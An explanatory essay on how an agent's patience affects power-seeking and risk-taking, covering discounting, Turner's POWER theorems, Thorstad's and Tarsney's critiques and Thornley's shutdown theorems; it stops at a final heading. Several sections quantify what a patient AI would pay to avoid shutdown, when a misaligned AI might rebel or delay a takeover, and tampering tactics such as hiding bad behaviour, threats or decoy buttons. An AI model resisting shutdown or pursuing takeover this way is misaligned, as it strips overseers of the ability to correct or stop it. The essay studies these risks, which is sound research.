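# Does greater patience make an agent seek more power or take fewer risks?

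## Patience, long life, risk aversion and power: what the question compares

In economics and decision theory, patience is the weight an agent gives to later rewards compared with earlier ones. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal, a government or a computer program. A perfectly patient agent values a reward due in a thousand years as much as the same reward today, while a very impatient one gives almost no weight to rewards beyond its next move. Researchers in economics, biology, political science and artificial intelligence have asked how patience affects the pursuit of power and the taking of risks, and have given two answers that seem to contradict each other.

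One claim is that patience makes an agent seek more power. Gaining power usually requires sacrifices now and brings benefits later, so an agent that values later benefits almost as much as immediate ones has the most reason to seek it.

The rival claim is that patience makes an agent cautious. An agent that values a long future has a lot to lose, and it could lose all of that future if a risky move fails.

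Both claims fit common experience. Training for a decade or building up a firm takes patience, and people with little to look forward to tend to be the ones who take desperate gambles. Both also have careful defenders. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and give money as an example. Extrapolating from their theorems, they conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to seek power by accumulating resources, to the detriment of any other agents around them.

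The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that people who no longer age, but can still die in accidents, would take fewer risks. Bhattacharya and Simpson (2014) set out and criticise his argument in *Life in Over-abundance*. Someone who dies today on the drive to the cinema loses fewer than eighty years of life, but a person who does not age could lose centuries, and the film is no better than before. Agar reckons that the film would have to be over a hundred times better for the decision to go to be as easy as it is now, and he expects such people to stay at home.

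### The discount factor and the effective horizon

The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. An agent multiplies a reward's value by γ for each step of delay. A reward of 100 that arrives in ten steps is worth 100 × γ¹⁰ now, which is about 35 if γ is 0.9, about 90 if γ is 0.99 and about 99 if γ is 0.999. The agent adds up all its discounted future rewards and picks the course of action with the largest total.

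An agent with discount factor γ that receives one unit of reward at every step forever has a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This total is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) applies the formula to trading: a γ of 0.99 gives an investor who rebalances daily a horizon of 100 trading days, and a γ of 0.95 gives one who rebalances weekly a horizon of 20 weeks. Twenty weeks contain 100 trading days, so the two investors look equally far ahead. It is therefore hard to judge an agent's patience from its discount factor without knowing how long a step lasts.

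Rewards beyond the effective horizon still have some weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps that contain all but a chosen fraction of the total weight. If that fraction is 5 per cent, the horizon is about three times as long.

| γ | Effective horizon, in steps | Value now of 100 units due in 100 steps | Steps that hold 95% of the weight |
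|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 90 | 2,995 |

Values of γ that look close together can give very different horizons. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planning program that counts only rewards with one that also assigns value to gaining information. At γ = 0.9, the two behaved identically on a diagnosis task and a bandit task (a choice among options with unknown payoffs), because the horizon was shorter than the sequence of observations each task required. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking program's success rate was higher by 7 percentage points on the diagnosis task and 22 on the bandit task. Most of that change came between γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, as the horizon grew from 20 steps to 100.

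Making an agent more patient does not always shift its choices in a single direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and then −50. With discount factor γ, the branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which peaks at 12.5 when γ is 0.5 and falls to about 0.5 when γ is 0.99. A very impatient agent discounts the 50 to almost nothing, and a very patient one counts the later loss almost in full, so both go left. Only agents in between go right. Anyone who claims that patience increases some behaviour therefore has to specify what the payoffs are and when they arrive.

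### Why a mortal agent acts like an impatient one

The hazard, h, is the chance per step that the agent dies or is destroyed, shut down or removed. If the agent collects rewards only while it exists, its combined discount factor is γ(1−h), because it survives each step with probability 1−h. A reward t steps away is then worth (γ(1−h))^t times as much as the same reward now. An agent with γ = 0.999 and a hazard of 10 per cent per step has a combined discount factor of 0.999 × 0.9, or about 0.9, which cuts its effective horizon from 1,000 steps to about 10. Even a perfectly patient agent (γ = 1) cannot have an effective horizon longer than 1/h steps.

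*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) uses the same product in a model of an AI system that humans may switch off. With γ = 0.99, a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step reduces the value of a stream of rewards from 100 units to about 50.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) gives the general result. For every state, action and way of behaving, an agent that discounts by γ and faces no hazard has the same value as one that does not discount but dies with probability 1−γ at each step. One can therefore read γ as the chance of surviving each step, and an observer who sees only ordinary choices cannot tell whether an agent is impatient or expects to die soon.

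If the agent does not know its own hazard, each step it survives is evidence that the hazard is low, so it discounts less steeply between two distant dates than between two near ones. Fedus and colleagues, following Sozou, explain that one natural spread of beliefs about the hazard gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+kt), where k is a positive constant. This is the "hyperbolic" curve that psychologists have found in humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger who offers a million dollars today or 1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million today, but many would also prefer 1.1 million in 366 days to a million in 365. Those who take the money today may be impatient, or they may doubt that the stranger will come back.

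Mortality and impatience are equivalent only under certain conditions, and much of the dispute about patience and power depends on those conditions. The most important is that the agent cannot control the hazard. A safe agent with γ = 0.9 and a patient agent under a 10 per cent hazard make nearly the same choices until someone offers them a way to remove the hazard. The patient agent could then extend its horizon from 10 steps to 1,000, while the safe agent would gain nothing.

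The agent must also not value anything that happens after its end. A parent who cares how their children will live does not lose everything at death, and the same could be true of a program whose goal is a lasting state of the world. Fedus and colleagues also assume that the agent is neutral towards risk, which needs closer examination.

### Caring about later, living long and disliking gambles

A patient woman has a fatal illness and perhaps a year to live. She plants walnut trees for her grandchildren and saves for their education. She also stops paying into her own pension and spends part of her savings on a long journey, and a bank clerk who saw only those transactions would think she was impatient. She has always disliked gambling and still buys no lottery tickets, yet she agrees to an operation that may kill her. She is as patient and as averse to gambles as before, but her status quo,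 meaning what she gets if she does not attempt a bold move such as the operation, has changed.

Agar's argument about longevity depends on an unstated premise, that people are patient. If one unit is the value of one good year now, someone with γ = 0.9 per year values eighty certain years at 9.998 units and a thousand at 10, so the extra 920 years are worth less to them than one good day now. With γ = 0.999, the two lives are worth 77 and 632 units. The longer life therefore gives only the patient person much more to lose on a car journey.

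Bhattacharya and Simpson object to a different part of Agar's argument. They say that people mostly ignore very small risks of death, and become less willing to take risks as they age, even though they have fewer years to lose. They add that even someone who calculated risks perfectly might go to the cinema, because the value of everyday outings far outweighs their tiny risk, and centuries indoors would also be a heavy loss. That last reply seems right, but it doesn't refute Agar's claim that people who do calculate will take fewer risks when they have more years to lose.

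Risk aversion is a separate trait. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, because each extra unit of resources is worth less to it than the last. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, a proposal for training AI systems to have this trait, describes a system that takes a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble averages $50. The example involves no delay, so γ does not affect the choice, and a patient agent may or may not be risk-averse.

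Patience and risk aversion are hard to separate when an agent gambles over length of life. Suppose an agent receives one unit of reward per step and must choose between 50 more steps of life for certain and an even chance of 100 steps or none. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the certain option has a value of 39.5 and the gamble 31.7. At γ = 0.999 the values are 48.8 and 47.6, and an agent that does not discount at all is indifferent. Here greater patience makes the agent less reluctant to gamble with its existence, contrary to the claim about caution, because the steps it could gain (51 to 100) come later than the steps it risks (1 to 50), so discounting reduces their value more.

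Calculations of this kind also assume that people are risk-neutral about the length of life, as economic models of uncertain survival usually do. In *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice*, Bommier (2006) points out this assumption and finds that, without it, time discounting depends directly on how a person feels about gambles over lifespan. Some of what economists measure as impatience could then be a dislike of such gambles.

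### Accumulation and grabs

An agent can seek power in very different ways. Accumulation means gaining power gradually through steps that do not risk the agent's existence, such as saving, training or making allies. A grab is a single attempt to gain a lot of power, such as a coup, that could destroy the agent or leave it with nothing if it fails.

Patience favours accumulation. Suppose an asset costs one unit now and returns 0.05 units at every later step. It is worth 0.45 units to an agent with γ = 0.9, about 5 with γ = 0.99 and about 50 with γ = 0.999, so any agent with γ above roughly 0.95 should buy it. There is no equally simple rule for attempts to seize power, because patience increases both what the agent could win and what it could lose. Whether patience favours an attempt depends on the odds, the timing and the status quo. Forethought describes an AI system that has goals its developers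 did not intend and expects them to modify it or shut it down as soon as it openly pursues those goals. Its status quo is poor, so it has little to lose by rebelling, even though the rebellion might fail.

A patient agent can thus consistently accumulate more and grab less. It can also accumulate first and grab later. IAI's essay *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* considers this possibility and faults the usual scenarios of swift attack for overlooking the advantages of a long-term strategy. Saklakov's model rules it out. In that model, the AI system does best to confront humans at once or never, because its position does not improve with time and every step of waiting adds a risk of shutdown. Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds and subtracts a fixed amount from the AI's payoff, so the model leaves out the danger that makes a seizure of power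 a grab. Waiting is better if the agent's chances of success grow faster than its exposure to shutdown.

The comparison also depends on how power is defined. Turner and colleagues count staying alive with options open as seeking power when the alternative is death. Under that definition, a patient agent that turns down a deadly gamble is both cautious and power-seeking, so the two claims are consistent in this case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that impatient optimal agents might also gather power, but of a kind that is useful in the short term, while patient ones might gather power that is useful in the long term.

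### What each kind of evidence can test

In a theorem, we can vary γ while holding everything else fixed, which is impossible in a study of living people. Theorems show whether a claim follows, and from which assumptions. Turner and colleagues measure power by averaging over many possible goals. Their results hold for optimal behaviour in environments with finitely many states, and they leave imperfect, learned behaviour to later work. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines how far such theorems bear on the likelihood that real AI systems will soon threaten humanity's existence.

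An experimenter cannot make a volunteer more patient but can raise the chance that a game continues after each round. If hazard and discounting are equivalent, this has the same effect as increasing patience. Experiments can therefore test whether a longer expected future changes how people treat one another, and in which direction. Because the stakes are small and nobody's survival depends on the outcome, experiments can study accumulation and modest gambles more easily than power grabs.

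Researchers can use population data on wealth, office-holding and deaths to test whether patient people end up with more power or take fewer risks, but patience, life expectancy and risk aversion are correlated with one another and with income, health and age. For example, older people are more cautious, which runs against the simple account that people with more years ahead take fewer risks because they have more to lose. But age may also make people less optimistic about their own luck, and a survey of risk-taking by age cannot separate that effect from the effect of having fewer years left.

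Researchers can set γ and the hazard directly in an artificial agent and observe its behaviour, as in the planning tasks where behaviour changed between γ values of 0.95 and 0.99. Such tests can show whether the predicted effects still occur when learning and planning are imperfect. Users of a chatbot built on a large language model cannot set γ. A tester can tell the chatbot how long it will keep running and see whether its choices change, but this varies its expected future and does not measure its patience, if it has any.

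## Theorems on optimal behaviour: how patience changes the pull of power

Turner and colleagues ask what an observer could predict about an ideal decision-maker's behaviour by knowing its surroundings but not its goal. They prove that some choices are best for most goals, and that these tend to leave the agent with more options. Only some of their theorems depend on how patient the agent is.

### Measuring power on a map without a destination

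Turner and colleagues model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This is a set of states and the actions available in each, where the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a state is everything on the screen at one moment. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent receives at every step it spends there. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the largest discounted total reward.

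Without a reward function, the process is like a map with no destination marked on it. Turner and colleagues consider many reward functions for the same map and give each a probability, which represents the observer's ignorance of what the agent wants. In the simplest version, each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The POWER of a state s is then

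POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward an optimal agent earns from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change it. The factor (1−γ)/γ converts the remaining total into an average reward per step. Without this factor, POWER would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

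A terminal state has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent has to stay there and the average reward is 1/2. A state that leads straight to three terminal states has a POWER of 3/4, because the agent will pick the one with the highest reward, and the highest of three random rewards averages 3/4. With k terminal states, POWER is k/(k+1).

Those values are the same for every γ, but on other maps POWER depends on patience. Turner gives the example of two flatmates who agree that one will choose today's ice-cream shop, which gives that flatmate more short-term power, and the other will choose where they live next year, which gives more long-term power. Similarly, a state that leads straight to two terminal states has a POWER of 2/3, while a state that leads first to a single in-between state and then to three terminal ones has a POWER of 1/2 + γ/4. The second state is therefore more powerful only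 if γ is above 2/3.

An impatient agent that moves to the first state and a patient agent that moves to the second are both seeking POWER, if each agent's POWER is measured at its own γ. So we can't say which of two agents seeks more POWER until we choose the γ to measure it with.

### What "most reward functions" means

An early version of the theorems applied only when each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution. Real goals are rarely like that, and Turner and colleagues later removed the restriction. They shuffle a reward function's rewards among the states, and they count a statement as holding for most reward functions if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of the shuffled versions support it as oppose it.

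Suppose a perfectly patient agent can either stop for good or go on and choose to stay in either a library or a garden. The three final states have rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 in some order. Stopping has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so going on is optimal in the other four.

The majority can be much larger or smaller than this. Turner describes a position in noughts and crosses where five of the possible moves end the game and a sixth leaves five further endings open. If the agent is patient enough and each ending is equally likely to be the best, the sixth move is optimal for half of all goals and each of the other five for a tenth. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, includes a general result that the share of goals that lead an agent to seek power grows with the amount of power at stake. Turner also extends the argument there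 to many non-optimal decision procedures.

### Where patience enters the proofs

Two central results, Propositions 6.6 and 6.9, hold for every discount factor γ. Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms, each with two places, and can never leave the room it enters. In the right-hand room it can stay in either place or move between them, but in the left-hand room it can stay in only one of them. The agent can copy on the right, step for step, anything it could do on the left. Entering the right-hand room therefore gives it more POWER and is optimal for most reward functions, whether γ is 0.1 or 0.99.

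The match must be exact, including its timing, and the agent must have no other way into either room, conditions that few real choices meet.

Proposition 6.12 and Theorem 6.13 cover far more environments, but only for a perfectly patient agent (γ = 1). Such an agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, so what happens on the way to its final state doesn't matter. Turner and colleagues can therefore ignore timing and compare only the states, or repeating loops of states, in which the agent could end up. If one choice makes a larger set of these available, most reward functions favour it. Models usually represent shutdown as a single terminal state, so Turner and colleagues conclude that perfectly patient agents tend to avoid it.

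Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is continuous in γ, so a small change in patience cannot make it jump. If one state has more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also has more when γ is close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the map and the rewards, and 0.99 may not be close enough.

Suppose an agent can either go straight to a stopping state, or walk through two corridor states and then choose between two final states. Four of these five states have a reward of 1 and one has a reward of 0. If the stopping state has the 0, the agent should walk. If either corridor state has it, the agent should stop, because it would miss a reward by walking. If either final state has it, the agent can choose the other, so walking and stopping are equally good.

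So for every γ between 0 and 1, even 0.999, two arrangements favour stopping and only one favours walking on to more options. At γ = 1, the single lost reward no longer counts, and only one arrangement favours either choice: it favours walking on. This result depends on some rewards being equal. If all five rewards differ, a sufficiently patient agent walks on in two thirds of the arrangements, but the smaller the differences, the more patient it has to be.

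No result in the main text shows that agents seek more power the more patient they are. The flatmates' case suggests why such a general theorem is hard to prove, since patience can change which of two states has more POWER. In his thesis, Turner shows how to carry some incentives over from one discount factor to another, but no such result could hold for every map.

In an early version of the paper, Turner and colleagues concluded that "farsighted" optimal agents would usually acquire resources and avoid deactivation. In the 2021 version, they conjecture that very patient agents accumulate resources, and they caution that they have not proved that superintelligent AI systems will seek power.

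### How strong the pull is: an illustration

The theorems don't determine how large the effect of patience is, but a small example can show it. An agent has two actions. One leads to a terminal state and the other to a hub, which leads to k terminal states. All rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

Let T be the reward for the lone terminal state, H the reward for the hub, and M the highest reward among the k states beyond it. The hub is the better choice if (1−γ)H + γM is greater than T. Because T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the chance of this equals the average of the left-hand side. H averages 1/2 and M averages k/(k+1), so the hub is optimal with probability

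(1−γ)/2 + γk/(k+1)

| Options beyond the hub | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.725 | 0.748 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.896 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.50 | 0.745 | 0.941 | 0.985 | 0.99 |

Patience strengthens the pull of options here, but most of the increase comes before γ reaches 0.9, because the extra options are only one step beyond the hub, well within the horizon of a fairly impatient agent. If the agent must pass through 50 states before choosing among three options, the probability is 0.5 + 0.25γ⁵⁰, which is 0.501 at γ = 0.9, 0.65 at γ = 0.99 and 0.74 at γ = 0.999. Patience therefore matters most when the options are about as far away as the agent's effective horizon.

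These figures are shares of all possible reward functions, and greater patience can still turn an individual agent away from the hub. With three options, 30 per cent of reward functions make a wholly impatient agent choose the lone terminal state and a wholly patient one choose the hub. Another 5 per cent do the reverse. For example, an agent with T = 0.6, H = 0.9 and M = 0.5 chooses the hub if it is impatient, because the hub has a higher reward than the terminal state. If it is patient, it chooses the terminal state, because nothing beyond the hub is as good. For the remaining 65 per cent, wholly impatient and wholly patient agents make the same choice.

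### Gains the agent can make later

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER differs little between two states if the agent can move back and forth between them. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a single step in each direction, the difference is at most 1−γ, so a perfectly patient agent has exactly the same POWER in both. POWER therefore differs from power in the everyday sense, such as money, land or influence, which people can often gain, lose and gain again.

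The same reasoning applies when becoming rich takes many steps. Suppose a poor agent can become rich in 50 steps. It can do so and then act as a rich agent would, so its POWER is at most 1 − γ⁵⁰ lower than a rich agent's. This limit is 0.99 at γ = 0.9, which rules out almost nothing, but it falls to 0.39 at γ = 0.99 and 0.05 at γ = 0.999. A very patient agent therefore loses little POWER by being poor now if it can still become rich, but loses a lot if that chance disappears permanently.

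This shows that theorems about POWER at high γ have more to do with keeping options open than with accumulating resources, so it is a large step from these theorems to the conjecture about resources. Patient agents should still buy an asset that pays for itself within their horizon.

An older model deals with resources directly. As Thorstad explains, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) divide the universe into regions and let an agent move resources between them over a fixed number of steps. In their example, the regions contain bits, and the agent can destroy a bit in one region to gain energy and use that energy to improve another region. They prove that an agent with no interest in a region will strip it of resources if this causes no overall loss and lets the agent achieve more elsewhere. An agent with a limited interest in the region will still do so if the gain elsewhere is large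 enough.

The agent in this model adds up its rewards without discounting them, so the model cannot show how the result varies with patience. An impatient agent might refuse an investment that takes many steps to produce a return. Thorstad objects that the result depends on how much weight the agent gives each region, which its designers would presumably choose. If they gave a large weight to the region where humans live, the same theorems would predict that the agent moves resources into it. That reading of the mathematics seems right, but it assumes that designers can make the agent adopt the weights they choose.

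### When the way to more options is dangerous

So far, every choice has had a certain outcome. Suppose instead that the agent can go to a safe hub with three options or attempt to reach a hub with 99. The attempt succeeds with probability q, and if it fails, the agent ends up in a terminal state. The safe hub has a POWER of 0.75, the large hub 0.99 and the terminal state 0.5. The attempt has more expected POWER if

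0.99q + 0.5(1−q) > 0.75

which requires q to be above about 0.51. The discount factor has dropped out. However patient the agent is, an attempt with a 40 per cent chance of success reduces its expected POWER and one with a 60 per cent chance increases it.

Patience affects the share of goals for which the attempt is optimal. At γ = 0, the share is one half whatever the odds, because the agent looks only at the next state. At γ = 1, it is 35 per cent if q is 0.3 and 72 per cent if q is 0.8. So in this example patience makes agents less likely to gamble when the odds are poor and more likely when they are good.

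Survival counts as power-seeking in this theory, so an agent that turns down the attempt when q = 0.3 is seeking POWER by playing safe. The theorems therefore support both caution and the pursuit of power, and cannot show which tendency is stronger.

If anything, POWER understates how bad death is. The formula treats a terminal state like any other, with an average reward of 1/2 at every later step, but many agents would get nothing after they die. If a failed attempt is worth 0 instead of 0.5, the attempt has the higher average only when q is above about 0.76. This threshold also doesn't depend on γ, because both hubs are one step away and the danger comes immediately.

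### When seeking POWER is a detour

Turner and colleagues show that an action leading to a greater ability to achieve goals can be less likely to be optimal, so the theory is not true by definition. In their example, a small map, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Any lasting outcome available from the less powerful state is also available from the more powerful one. Yet even at γ = 1, the action that leads to the more powerful state is optimal with probability 1/3, and the other with probability 2/3.

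An agent that does not yet know what it wants is better off starting in the more powerful state, but one that does know may have a more direct route. Someone who wants to be a plumber can begin an apprenticeship at sixteen. A university degree would keep more careers open, including plumbing, but it would delay this person's start. Greater patience would make them mind the delay less, but it would not give them a reason to get the degree.

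POWER also counts options that an agent might never find. Turner and colleagues imagine a state with an astronomical number of actions, where two actions lead to two different rare endings and all the others lead to the same third ending. An optimal agent can choose among all three, but an agent that learns by trying actions at random will in practice discover only one. A state with two endings that are easy to find would be more useful to it. Nobody can calculate POWER exactly for a realistic environment, although researchers have computed it in small simulated worlds.

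### Do the theorems predict what an agent will do?

Thorstad objects to using these theorems as evidence that AI is dangerous, but several of his objections also apply to the narrower claim about patience. One is that Turner and colleagues give no detailed argument for their conjecture about resources. They show that agents tend to preserve options, but an agent can do that without taking everything in reach. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. A patient agent also loses little POWER by leaving resources that it can collect later, which strengthens Thorstad's objection.

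Another objection concerns how states are counted. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem that holds for every γ implies that most reward functions favour going there. In a simple version, the agent chooses between a hub that leads to 99 dream states and one that leads to three working states, and Dreamland would be optimal for 97 per cent of goals at γ = 1.

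Thorstad thinks either response is awkward for Turner and colleagues. If a sophisticated agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, then we can infer little about its preferences from the number of states, and the argument about shutdown loses its basis. If the agent would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make it harmless.

Turner's approach to the choice of model offers a partial reply. He argues that if deactivation is a single state, no reasonable map would lead most agents to accept it, and he does not claim that any particular map is accurate. Thorstad's example challenges the assumption that deactivation is a single state. Whether it is one state or thousands depends on what the agent's goals distinguish, and a theorem that shuffles rewards among states takes the list of states as given.

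Thorstad also questions whether a result about "most reward functions" bears on the behaviour of any one agent. An agent acts on the goals it has, whatever it would have done if its rewards had gone to other states. Counting reward functions can help an outsider predict the agent's behaviour only if its goals could easily have been different in the relevant way. Thorstad's example is a person who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these acts would rank a harmful one above helping, but that is no reason to expect an ordinary person to harm her.

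For the question about patience, this is the most important objection. In the three-option example, an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal should expect greater patience to make the agent more likely to choose the hub, but one who knows the goal can work out the answer, and in one case in twenty complete patience turns the agent away from the hub. The theorems are best read as describing what to expect when the goal is unknown, and they become less useful as the observer learns more about it.

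Thorstad also objects, less convincingly, that an agent could seek power by shutting itself down if it regards shutdown as best. This is true if the average in the POWER formula is taken over the agent's own beliefs about its rewards. But Turner intends the average to represent an outsider's ignorance of those rewards, and with shuffled or independent rewards, a shutdown state has low POWER even if a particular agent prefers it.

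Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts that the existing theorems depend on special environments and on agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards, and tries to preserve what is right in them with fewer assumptions. His agents move through a decision tree, a finite series of choices and chance events, and care only about the final outcome. As in the work of Turner and colleagues, the agent's goal is unknown, and every way of shuffling its values among the outcomes is equally likely.

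These agents have no discount factor and do not mind how many steps they take to reach an outcome, so they behave like perfectly patient agents. Tarsney concludes that power is useful for most final goals, but that in many situations we cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. He expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power because, in the extreme case, an option that let an agent bring about any outcome would serve it at least as well as any other option, whatever it wanted.

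Even where most goals favour power, how far an agent would go to get it is an open question. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that many agents will pursue power from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of catastrophe. More money would help him achieve many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues count the goals for which an option is best, and they give a goal full weight even if the option is only slightly better than the alternative. To learn what an agent would sacrifice to keep its options, one has to compare what it would lose with what it would gain, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley does in his theorems about shutdown.

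## What a patient agent would pay to avoid being shut down

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A program that does nothing meets the first two requirements but is not useful. Thornley proves three theorems about why it is hard to meet all three requirements at once.

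### Which agents care about the button

In Thornley's first theorem, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the chance of a press. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, does not mind tampering in itself, and prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. He proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what would happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers shutdown. Even a slight preference is enough, because the agent gives up nothing by tampering.

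The second theorem implies that such preferences are common. In Thornley's example, an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and for a life of either length it prefers more facts to fewer. He assumes that its preferences are complete, which means that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or considers them exactly equal. If three facts in a short life are exactly as good as two in a long life, then four facts in a short life must be better than two in a long one. Each long life can therefore equal at most one short life, so the agent must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one.

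### How patience raises the price

In practice, tampering with the shutdown button uses time, energy and computing power that the agent could put toward its goals. Thornley's third theorem shows why losing these resources is less likely to deter a patient agent.

Thornley describes each possible course of events as a list of numbers, one for each step, that measure how far the agent achieves its goals. The list ends if someone presses the button. He makes four assumptions:

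- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
- It cares only about the numbers in the list and the time of shutdown.
- Its preferences are complete.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

Thornley calls an agent perfectly patient if the order of the numbers makes no difference to it, so that 1, 0, 3, 4 is as good as 0, 3, 4, 1. For the theorem, he measures lesser degrees of patience by the trades an agent accepts instead of by a discount factor. A patient agent will give up e units at one step to gain k × e units at a later one, and will turn down an extra e units at the earlier step if taking them means losing l × e units at the later one. The more patient the agent, the smaller k and l can be. If an agent discounts by γ per step and the trade spans 10 steps, k and l must be above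 1/γ¹⁰, which is about 2.9 at γ = 0.9, 1.1 at γ = 0.99 and 1.01 at γ = 0.999.

The proof compares two courses of events that are identical until someone presses the shutdown button in one of them. Suppose the agent prefers the one in which it continues. Because it is patient, it would like that one even more if it gave up e units now and gained k × e later. By transitivity, it prefers making this trade and surviving to making no trade and being shut down, so it will give up e units to prevent the press.

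If the agent prefers shutdown to continuing, its patience makes it like continuing even less when that means gaining e units now and losing l × e later. It therefore prefers shutdown to continuing on those terms, and will forgo e units to cause the press. If it is indifferent between continuing and shutdown, both arguments apply, and what it does depends on which future is available.

A more patient agent needs a smaller k, so it will make a larger sacrifice for the same later gain. Thornley returns to the agent that discovers facts and supposes that it would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. He also supposes that it is indifferent between shutting down now and continuing for one more step without finding anything. This agent would give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown at the second and find 101 facts there. A more patient agent would give up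 more than 50 for the same 101.

In this example, the agent values survival only for what it can do with the extra time. It would not give up 50 facts for a step in which it expected to find ten. So the theorem does not show that patient agents value survival for its own sake. An agent that expected its future to be bad would give something up to be shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case from work by Martin and colleagues (2016), in which every reward is negative until shutdown and zero afterwards. An optimal agent in that case shuts down as soon as it can.

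### An illustration: the price of removing one threat

To quantify the effect of patience, suppose an agent earns one unit of reward per step, and there is a 10 per cent chance that humans will permanently shut it down 10 steps from now. It faces no other danger, and it can remove this one by giving up some reward now.

The rewards from step 10 onwards are worth γ¹⁰/(1−γ) now. Paying raises the agent's chance of receiving them by 10 percentage points, so the most it would pay is

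0.1 × γ¹⁰/(1−γ)

| γ | Value of an endless life | Most the agent would pay | Greatest risk of immediate shutdown it would accept instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 3.5% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.0 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99 | 9.9% |

The most patient of these agents would give up about 280 times as much as the least patient. Most of the difference comes from its effective horizon, which is 100 times as long. The rest comes from discounting less over the 10 steps before the shutdown. If each agent lost one unit at every step instead of earning one, it would give up the same amount to make shutdown 10 percentage points more likely.

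A patient agent will give up a lot to remove a threat only if it would be fairly safe afterwards. If the agent with γ = 0.999 also faces a 1 per cent hazard at every step from other dangers, the most it would give up falls from 99 units to about 8, because it will probably not survive for most of the future it is trying to protect.

The amounts above are certain losses that the agent survives, but resisting could also cause a shutdown. Suppose the agent gives up nothing to resist, but humans may notice and shut it down at once. It should then resist only if the chance of this is below 0.1 × γ¹⁰, shown in the last column of the table. The factor 1/(1−γ) cancels because a longer horizon increases what the agent could save and what it could lose in the same proportion.

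The agent with γ = 0.999 would therefore give up 99 units to remove the threat, but would not accept a 10 per cent risk of immediate shutdown to do so. As γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the amount the agent would give up grows elevenfold, while the risk it would accept grows by less than one percentage point.

### Making tampering too expensive

As one remedy, Thornley considers training agents to be impatient by giving them less reward for later achievements. If tampering means giving up 20 units in the example above, the agents with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 are deterred, but the one with γ = 0.999 is not. But impatience also makes agents less useful. An agent with γ = 0.99 would turn down many projects that take several hundred steps to produce a reward. Designers would have to find a level of patience high enough for the work but low enough that tampering always requires giving up more than the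 agent is willing to.

Another remedy is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the shutdown button. But an agent can stop people from pressing it in many ways, such as hiding bad behaviour, making threats or building a decoy button. Thornley argues that an agent punished for some of these might learn to avoid only those, and that nobody understands AI systems well enough to check. A patient agent would also put more resources into looking for a method its training did not cover. Even an agent with a general dislike of tampering might still tamper if it came across an unusually good opportunity.

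### What an agent can learn from a request to stop

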